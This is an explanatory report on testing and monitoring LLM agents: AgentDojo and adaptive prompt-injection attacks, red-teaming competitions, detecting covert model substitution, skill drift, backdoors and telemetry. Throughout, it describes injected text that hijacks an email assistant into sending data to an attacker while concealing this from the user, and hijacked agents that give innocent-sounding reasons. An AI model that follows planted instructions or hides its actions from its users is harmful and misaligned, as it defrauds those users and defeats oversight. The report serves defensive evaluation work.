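SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores within each cluster. When scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the standard error grows. In the example it rises from 2.1 to 6.7 points, the same as for 20 single runs. Miller found a similar gap in real data. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes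 the correction for repeated runs.

Whether the correction is needed depends on what the tester wants to know. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. In the example, the tester knows the benchmark accuracy quite precisely because every task gave the same result ten times. The 6.7 points apply to generalized accuracy, which matters more to an office whose mail will never match the test exactly.

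With a fixed budget, adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating existing ones. Miller gives an example where success rates on the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between tasks remain.

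Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise without repeated runs, unless the agent will also run at that setting. A model that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time at normal temperature may give it every time at 0, while one that gives it 40 per cent of the time may never give it. This can shift the average score, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the smallest variance that repetition could achieve.

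### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* has been the most common security test for agents for several years. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it to measure how well agents withstand indirect prompt injection. It simulates four environments with working tools: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to another account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment produces 629 security cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. These cases are clustered in two ways, since many share a user task and many share an injection task.

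AgentDojo plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a web page. One program then checks the agent's reply and the state of the environment before and after the run to determine whether the agent did what the user wanted. Another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose programs over a model grader because an injection could hijack the grader.

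Evaluating a defence for an LLM agent requires three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. This last figure is not enough by itself, because an agent that refuses every task would score 0, the best possible result. One early detector blocked many attacks but also stopped so much legitimate work that benign utility fell significantly.

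The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. With no attack under way, the best models solved less than 66 per cent of tasks. Against GPT-4o, a generic injection succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the Slack environment, but the success rate was 0 for one travel task that required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two, which the checking program counted as a failed attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises such coarse judgements and finds that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on yes-or-no checks.

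Researchers were still using AgentDojo in October 2026, but not always in the same form. *SecPO* (2026) used all the tasks for its fixed attack but only 80 task pairs, none from the banking suite, for attacks that adapt to the defence. *Heads of Security* (2026) left out two workspace tasks for one model and five for another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models at temperature 0. Such results are hard to compare, and small subsets can't establish very low attack success rates. If no attack succeeded on 80 independent pairs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate would still be 3.7 per cent, and clustering among the pairs would raise it. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

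AgentDojo's tasks are also short, with an average of three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026). AgentDyn adds longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. In some, the agent has to follow helpful instructions from third parties, as *StepGuard* (2026) notes. This makes the test harder for detectors, because one that flags every instruction in a document would block legitimate work.

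### Attacks made for the system under test

Testing an agent only with known attacks can give a false impression of safety. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed this in January 2025 with AgentDojo and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the British institute to develop new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without being adapted to them.

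CAISI also examined five attacker goals separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the goals differed widely in both success rate and potential damage. Running a malicious program, for instance, had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance on each independent try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The smaller rise implies that the chances varied a lot between attacks, with some succeeding easily and about a fifth failing all 25 times. Even an attack that failed every time could have a success rate of up to 11 per cent per try, by the same calculation as for the 300 clean runs.

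In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. Their program revises the planted text based only on whether earlier versions succeeded. They tested ten defences and found that testing with fixed attacks often greatly overstated the defences' strength. One detector stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 per cent of the adapted attacks. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better. Attacks worked best when the user let the content determine what the agent should do. A request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" would be riskier than one that names the bills and the accountant.

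### What red-teaming adds

In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for failures that the writers of a fixed test did not foresee. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how Scale AI does this for business customers. The team first lists about 15 categories of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each, and then runs automated prompts before human testers take over. In one project for a professional services firm, the human testers got the agents to break their rules 68 per cent of the time. The article does not give the number of attempts, so the margin of error cannot be calculated.

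*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a much larger exercise, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British institute and several AI developers. CAISI helped to analyse the results. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including coding and the use of graphical interfaces. An attack succeeded only if the agent performed a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply concealed the action. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply, although nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

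Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both developers have since released newer models. Overall, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, but participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. The rates also depend on which targets participants chose and how skilled they were.

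The rates also don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation before the agent's final turn and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. But participants could not spread an attack over several turns.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that participants were not running out of weaknesses to find. It also reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was less common. An operator who tests a weak model only with attacks designed for that model may therefore underestimate its risk.

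### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then serve millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Anthropic for estimating how the model will behave across the larger number. A request that received a safe reply might have received a harmful one if the model had been sampled again. The method therefore uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single pass or failure.

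Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume, based on the statistics of extreme values, that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

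Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the one-in-100 level is 0.001 and the one-in-1,000 level is 0.01. If *Q* is the level, −log *Q* in base 10 has fallen from 3 to 2, or to ⅔ of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 1.33 at one in 10,000 and 0.89 at one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.13. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce the behaviour roughly 13 per cent of the time, although no request in the test did so more than about 1 per cent of the time. The actual method converts each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*) and fits a straight line to the ten highest values.

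Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, that share was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the last two figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values.

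A developer can take these results as a warning that a model with no failures in testing may still fail later, but can't use them to certify a failure rate. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because measuring harmful replies in general takes many samples per request. The models are old, and the largest extrapolation was a thousandfold. The forecast also rests on only ten values, so a different sample of test requests could give a different answer. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would resemble those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones. They also suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model is to a failure.

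### After the agent has passed

Suppose the office manager's firm runs 300 test sessions without a failure, then uses the assistant for 50 sessions a day. Within six days, it will have handled as many real sessions as test sessions. The test could not rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, which would mean a bad session every two days on average. A longer test without a failure could rule out lower rates, but only for mail and requests like those in the test, and strangers can keep sending newsletters that differ from the tested ones.

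The firm cannot rely on the manager to notice a failure either, because an agent can carry out a harmful action and still give its user an innocent reply, as the successful attacks in the competition show. A person or program must therefore check the record of what the assistant did. This is harder than grading a test. AgentDojo's programs can recognise a hijacked agent because the researchers planted the attack and know what it was meant to achieve, but a detector has no such information when a real newsletter arrives.

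## Detecting that the model or its tools have changed

The firm's 300 clean test sessions are evidence only about the system it tested. Most firms reach a language model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt over the internet and sends back the reply. The provider runs the model and can change it at any time, so the assistant the office manager uses today may not be the one her firm tested.

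The provider might update the model without announcing it, substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one, or quantize the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer digits to save memory. An intruder might tamper with the weights. The material around the model can change too, including the system prompt (instructions that the software puts before every request), the retrieval index (a store of documents that the system searches for passages) and the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and which arguments it takes.

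*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from 2025. The chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

The firm can easily detect changes to files it stores itself, such as its system prompt. It can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes, and compare it with the hash from the day of the test. It can't hash a model on someone else's server, so it has to infer a change from the model's replies.

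### Comparing two samples of replies

An unchanged model's replies also vary, so one unfamiliar reply is not evidence of a change. A two-sample test compares many replies at once. The firm picks a fixed set of probe prompts and collects reference replies while it still trusts the system. Later it sends the same prompts with the same settings, measures the distance between the old and new replies, and works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

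Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this to language models with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *y* and *y*′ are replies from the reference system *P*, and *z* and *z*′ are replies to the same prompt from the new system *Q*, then

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where E means the average and *k* is a measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a very simple *k*, the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. If the two systems are identical, a reply from one resembles replies from the other as much as it resembles its own kind, and the terms cancel out.

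Suppose the probe is "Describe the sea in two words", each word is one token, and the firm has three replies from each period.

| Pairs | Replies | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference | vast blue, vast blue, deep blue | (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 |
| Within the new sample | cold grey, vast grey, cold grey | (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 |
| One reply from each | nine pairs, two of which share "vast" | 2/9 = 0.22 |

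The distance is 1.33 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.22, or 2.22. To see whether that is large, the firm runs a permutation test. It pools the six replies, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and computes the distance each time. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real division should be no more likely than any other to have a large distance. The p-value is the share of divisions with a distance at least as large as the real one. The real division has the largest distance of the ten, so the p-value is 10 per cent.

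That misses the usual 5 per cent level, and a test with three replies on each side can never reach it, however different the replies are. With four on each side, there are 35 possible divisions, so the p-value can be as low as 3 per cent. Real tests use several prompts, compare only replies to the same prompt, and try a random selection of divisions because there are too many to try them all.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at the 5 per cent level in simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. Power, also called recall, is the chance of detecting a real change. The changes were quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization. The test also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. Further training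 on one subject evidently changes how a model writes about others.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were as far from the published weights as a different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to judge those providers by today. A difference also need not mean worse answers, since on a coding task the distance was only moderately related to the change in accuracy. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that the company did not see the results before publication.

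### Audits of substituted models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that small substitutions are hard to detect from text alone. They trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its quantized version, but accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Other researchers had earlier used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its model family at best, and a system prompt could often change even that answer.

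Gao's equality test also did poorly in their experiments. On smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20 per cent. Gao and colleagues' higher median power may partly reflect the inclusion of larger changes, such as watermarks. When the altered version of a larger model produced only a fifth of the replies, the test did no better than chance. This weakness matters for accidental faults as well as dishonest providers, because a fault like Anthropic's leaves most replies unchanged. At its worst, that fault affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

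Larger substitutions are easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The audit fingerprinted each endpoint by sending it a set of chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers were most similar. Eleven endpoints (46 per cent) looked like a model other than the one on sale. At two of the three services, for example, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

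To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints whose models they knew, three honest and three substituted:

| Method | False-positive rate | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

A fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it, and neither method can establish why a seller's endpoint differs. An endpoint can also match the real model's fingerprint and still perform worse. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent for the official API. A firm that checked only the model's identity would have missed this, so it makes sense for firms to rerun some of their own tasks as well.

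Hardware can give stronger evidence of which model is running than the model's replies can. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can produce cryptographic proof of the software and weights it has loaded. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests to a small model, using one reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3 per cent. But the provider has to offer it, and users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

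### Cheaper signals than text

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "blue" falls from 60 to 57 per cent, ten sampled replies are unlikely to show the change, but the log-probability falls from −0.51 to −0.56.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They do this ten times in each period and average each token's log-probability, because rounding and server load make the values fluctuate. They measure change as the mean absolute difference between the tokens' old and new averages, and use a permutation test to compute the p-value. Such a short prompt works because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which shifts the probabilities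 slightly whatever the prompt.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by only a single step of further training. It was more accurate than two older methods and about a thousand times cheaper. However, it needs log-probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues removes this requirement by using near-ties. At temperature 0, a model almost always gives the same first token each time it receives a prompt, except on a few prompts where two tokens are nearly tied, as they were for Feynman's birthplace. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears. Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than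 one answer. In each later check, they send five of these prompts three times each and compare the answers with 50 reference answers to each prompt.

One prompt would not be enough, because all three answers will agree a quarter of the time when a tie is perfectly even and nothing has changed. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

| Method | What it needs from the API | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUROC |
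|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Near-ties | one token | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model equality testing | 50 tokens per reply | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | short answers | $332 | 0.88 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The figures for near-ties come from a larger set of altered models, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows. On that larger set, equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Its score in the table is low because most of the changes were much smaller than those it was designed to find.

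Both methods also found apparent changes in live services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to stay fixed. The researchers contacted four providers, and none confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. The near-tie method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which requests for an older Mistral model had started going to a different model.

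### Testing every hour

Inexpensive tests can be run often, but each run is another chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5 per cent significance level gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. With 24 independent hourly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. A firm that got false alarms on about five days out of seven would probably soon stop looking at them.

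For their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the 5 per cent level with a much stricter rule. They reported a change only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. This is Denning's simple test with *d* = 12. It reduces false alarms but will miss some of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because the providers did not say which changes were real.

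A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose one near-tied prompt gave "A" half the time in the reference period, and the firm suspects a change would raise this to 90 per cent. The firm starts with a stake of 1. Each "A" multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each "B" multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average.

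By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5 per cent, the firm raises an alert when the stake reaches 20, which takes six consecutive "A" answers (1.8⁶ is about 34). The firm can check the stake after every answer for as long as it likes, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent. A change that favours "B" would shrink the stake, but the firm can cover both directions by putting half its starting stake on each.

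Statisticians call this kind of running stake an e-process. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses the same principle to build a sequential version of the MMD test, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) reports detecting changed behaviour with hundreds of prompts. The guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities and, according to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), weakens when they are estimated from a limited sample.

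This simple version reacts slowly after a long quiet period. While nothing changes, the stake shrinks, because one "A" and one "B" together multiply it by 0.36. After a quiet month of hourly checks, it would take nearly another month of "A" answers to recover. Change-point methods avoid this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the operator has to balance false alarms against delay, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If the alert threshold is *c*, the average wait for a false alarm is at least *c* checks. With hourly checks and a threshold of 8,760, that is at least a year, and a complete shift to "A" would still raise an alert within 16 hours.

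Some firms instead track quality by having a second language model grade the replies, but that grader can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of replies that people have already scored. The replies never change, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones changes, the grader must have changed. An alternative procedure in the same paper raised alarms on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

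### Tools and skills that go out of date

A firm can detect changes to its tool definitions by hashing them, since the agent's software has to load their text anyway. But a tool can also stop working as expected when the firm's files haven't changed. This often affects skills, which are written instructions that an agent reuses for a job such as setting up a web service. A skill may name a software version, web address or login method that a third party later changes.

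*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats each assumption that a skill relies on as a contract with the outside world. A version number in an installation command is a contract, but the same number in a comment is not, because the skill works the same if that version disappears. The paper's program, SkillGuard, collects every mention of an address, version or setting. A language model then identifies which of these the skill depends on, and the program checks only those against known changes or live sources such as package registries.

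They compared it with other methods on a benchmark of 281 changes that broke a skill's assumptions and 599 cases in which nothing relevant had changed:

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text differencing | 30% | low |
| Scanning declared software dependencies | 11% | 10% |
| Probing every address, version and setting | 30% | 40% |
| Extracting contracts in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
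| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| Canary execution (simulated) | perfect | 0% |

Canary execution means running the skill in a safe copy of its environment to see whether it still works. Its perfect score is an upper bound, because it comes from a simulation that assumed every skill had a complete environment to run in. The 40 per cent false-positive rate for probes shows why the contracts help. Many of the values the probes checked were in examples or documentation links, where a change does no harm.

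SkillGuard's recall depends heavily on the language model it uses. Recall was 76 per cent with the best of five models and 24 per cent with the worst. In a live trial on 49 real skills, SkillGuard flagged 14, of which 12 were out of date, and missed another ten that were also out of date. Its precision was 86 per cent and its recall 55 per cent. With only 14 alerts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for precision runs from about 60 to 96 per cent. The researchers later decided that the two false alarms had been real changes, but kept the original figures.

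With its best model, the program detected all changes to addresses and version numbers, but only 60 to 67 per cent of changes to settings or data formats. It is a maintenance tool, and Fan and colleagues did not test it against attackers. An attacker who added a hidden instruction to a tool's description, but left its address, version and arguments alone, might not violate any contract. A hash would show that the description had changed, but a person would still have to read it.

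### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Methods that compare replies can only detect changes that affect the replies to the prompts the firm sends. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does something harmful. If no probe contains the trigger, the replies may match the reference perfectly, even if the firm repeats the same probes every hour.

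Log-probability tracking might still detect when someone adds a backdoor to a clean model, since the extra training changes the weights and could shift the probabilities after "x". Chauvin and colleagues name backdoors as one reason to monitor APIs, but they tested only ordinary further training, removing weights and adding random noise. If the model already had the backdoor when the firm collected its reference replies, even a perfect change detector would miss it, and finding the trigger might require looking at the model's internal activity.

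## What has to be recorded for monitoring to work

A firm that rents its model through an API cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so it can only record what went into the model, what came out and what the agent did next. These records are called telemetry, and most of them are lost unless someone arranges to keep them. For example, the software that runs the email assistant's loop builds a prompt and sends it without keeping a copy.

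### One request in eight stages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide a request into eight stages and list what a defender could record at each. They assume that the agent finds and calls its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this, although their argument doesn't depend on it. For Tuesday's request to the email assistant, the stages would leave roughly this evidence:

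| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User prompt | The manager asks the assistant to forward the day's bills | Her words, her account, the time |
| 2. Tool discovery | The software asks which tools are available | Tool names, descriptions and their hashes |
| 3. Assembled prompt | The software joins the system prompt, tool descriptions and request | The exact text, the order of its parts, the model's name |
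| 3*. Retrieval and memory | The software or model fetches stored documents or notes, if there are any | Their identifiers, sources, ranks and hashes |
| 4. Model's plan | The model writes a tool call | The proposed call, any visible reasoning, the token count |
| 5. Tool execution | The software searches, reads or sends mail | Arguments, results, errors, permission checks |
| 6. Final prompt | The software adds the results to the text | Which results it added, and where |
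| 7. Final answer | The model writes its summary | The raw reply |
| 8. Delivery | The manager receives the summary | The text she saw, after any filtering |

Stages 3 to 5 can repeat many times. The stranger's newsletter enters at stage 5 through a read_message call, and the builder's invoice leaves at the same stage two calls later. If the firm kept only stages 1 and 8, as a simple chat log does, it would have an ordinary request, an innocent summary and no evidence of the theft. A firm that buys a finished assistant from a vendor may be unable to see more than that. Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous audit logging infeasible with such limited access and call on cloud providers to make more of the process visible.

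They match the evidence to fourteen categories of threat from a forthcoming Singaporean technical reference: prompt injection, adversarial inputs, gradual manipulation of replies, denial of service, poisoning of live data, tampering with the live model, leaks of sensitive data, leaks between customers' sessions, leaks of training data, model theft, watermark removal, model drift, misinformation and misuse.

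The paper's abstract calls system-level monitoring "the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment", ahead of better models, but its introduction calls it only "one of the primary barriers". It argues that tests cover only the attacks that testers foresee, and that filters on single inputs or outputs miss problems that span several stages. The milder claim is easier to accept, because this is a position paper that reports no recall or false-positive rate for any signal and doesn't compare monitoring with alternatives such as giving agents fewer permissions.

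### Signals for three kinds of threat

For indirect injections that arrive through a tool, Zhang and colleagues would record whether the result has the expected fields, data types and lengths, whether it reads as data or as an instruction, and where in the prompt the software inserts it, since models tend to give extra weight to text near the end. These signals suit tools with narrow outputs. For example, they would show that a weather service had returned a paragraph of instructions in a yes-or-no field.

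They work less well for an inbox. An email body is free text of any length, so almost every message fits the expected format, and legitimate messages often contain instructions like "please pay by Friday". The newest message is also usually near the end of the assistant's prompt. For retrieved documents, the paper adds the source, author, age, rank and a hash of each passage. An investigator could use these to find a document that often appears shortly before a violation, or one that somebody recently changed.

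Adversarial inputs are crafted to get past a filter or exploit a model's sensitivities. Some contain disguised characters, so the paper recommends counting invisible characters, comparing the text with its standard Unicode form, and recording the number of tokens per character. Ordinary English has about one token for every four characters, and text broken up by hidden characters has more tokens per character. Emoji and some languages use invisible characters legitimately, so a count above zero is only weak evidence of an attack.

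Other adversarial inputs use ordinary characters but disguise their meaning. Two signals can help detect them: the distance between the input's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and those of past harmless requests, and disagreement between a classifier based on surface wording and one based on the embedding. For images, software can extract any text and check whether it matches the caption.

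A runaway loop is an agent that keeps planning or calling tools without finishing. The paper's signals for this are a step counter, the rate at which the session uses tokens, and the similarity of each step to earlier ones. It also suggests recording the number of tool calls per request and the length of the queue of waiting calls. Its example limit is 100,000 tokens, but it gives no evidence for that number. Tuesday's request led to seven calls, but the same request after a long holiday could easily lead to 200. The similarity check helps here because it can distinguish reading 200 different messages, which is real work, from reading one message 200 times, which probably isn't.

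### Spans, traces and a sample record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for these records. If every vendor named them differently, a detector written for one agent would not work on another. The basic OpenTelemetry record is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, an end time and named attributes. A trace is the tree of spans for one request, in which every span except the root records its parent's identifier.

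OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* represents one run of an agent as an "invoke_agent" span, which can hold the agent's name, version and conversation identifier. Model calls and tool calls have their own spans. If the assistant makes one tool call at a time, Tuesday's session produces 16 spans: one for the run, eight for model calls and seven for tool calls.

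The table shows how the hijacked seventh step might look under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | every span |
| Span ID | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | every span |
| Parent span ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | every span below the top |
| Name | execute_tool send_message | recommended format |
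| Start and end | 6 October 2026, 09:14:07.210 to 09:14:07.655 | every span |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | required |
| gen_ai.tool.name | send_message | recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.type | function | recommended if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_07 | recommended if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | to: billing@stranger.example; attachment: builder-invoice.pdf | opt-in |
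| gen_ai.tool.call.result | status: sent | opt-in |

The recipient appears only in the arguments, which are opt-in. With default settings, the correct and hijacked sessions would produce the same record for this step, apart from identifiers and times. The conventions also advise against capturing prompts and replies by default, because they are sensitive and often large. For live systems where that is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. It has not yet documented a common format for those references.

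Operators may keep only a sample of their traces to save money. An operator that keeps one trace in ten at random has a 90 per cent chance of losing a single hijacked session. Under the conventions, a program that stores content separately should run even when sampling drops the span.

The conventions are still unfinished. Wang's (2026) vendor blog post, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. A reference in *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident records of agent runs, lists no tagged releases a week later. It also notes that the attribute for the model's provider has a new name, so a detector that searches for the old one could stop working after an upgrade.

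Logs that use the same names for their fields also may not mean the same things by them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that records with the same structure can differ in meaning, and that even detailed logs may provide too little evidence for a particular claim. For example, the platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) records which tools an agent planned to use and compares them with the ones it used. In the hijacked session, the assistant planned to search, read and send, and then did all three, so this comparison would not reveal the hijacking.

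### Which input led to which action

Provenance is the record of which input led to which action. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often follow a value from the file it came from to the message it ended up in. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, and nothing in the token shows which part of that text mattered. The trace can show that the newsletter was in the prompt when the model wrote the stranger's address, but the manager's request, the electricity bill and the system prompt were there too, so the trace doesn't show which of them led the model to write it.

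One cautious approach is to mark every action as influenced by everything the model has read so far. This includes every possible source in the session but doesn't show which ones influenced a particular action. The assistant read all four messages on Tuesday before it sent anything, so both outgoing emails, including the correct one, would be marked as influenced by the newsletter.

Matching values is more precise. If the stranger's address appears only in the newsletter, the argument almost certainly came from there. However, the match fails if the model rewrites the value, and some instructions leave no value to match. For example, if text in the newsletter led the assistant to skip a bill, the only evidence would be a missing call.

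The firm could also compare repeated runs with and without the newsletter, as Dabas and colleagues did with irrelevant memories. If the assistant wrote to the stranger in nine of ten runs with the newsletter and in none of ten without it, the newsletter would clearly be the cause. This requires 20 runs, simulated tools that don't send real mail, a full copy of the original inputs, and a model the provider hasn't changed in the meantime.

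Monitoring can also draw on the model's stated reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from its saved state, so the system should record it as the agent works. However, the model writes these reasons itself, and a hijacked agent may write innocent-sounding reasons for its actions.

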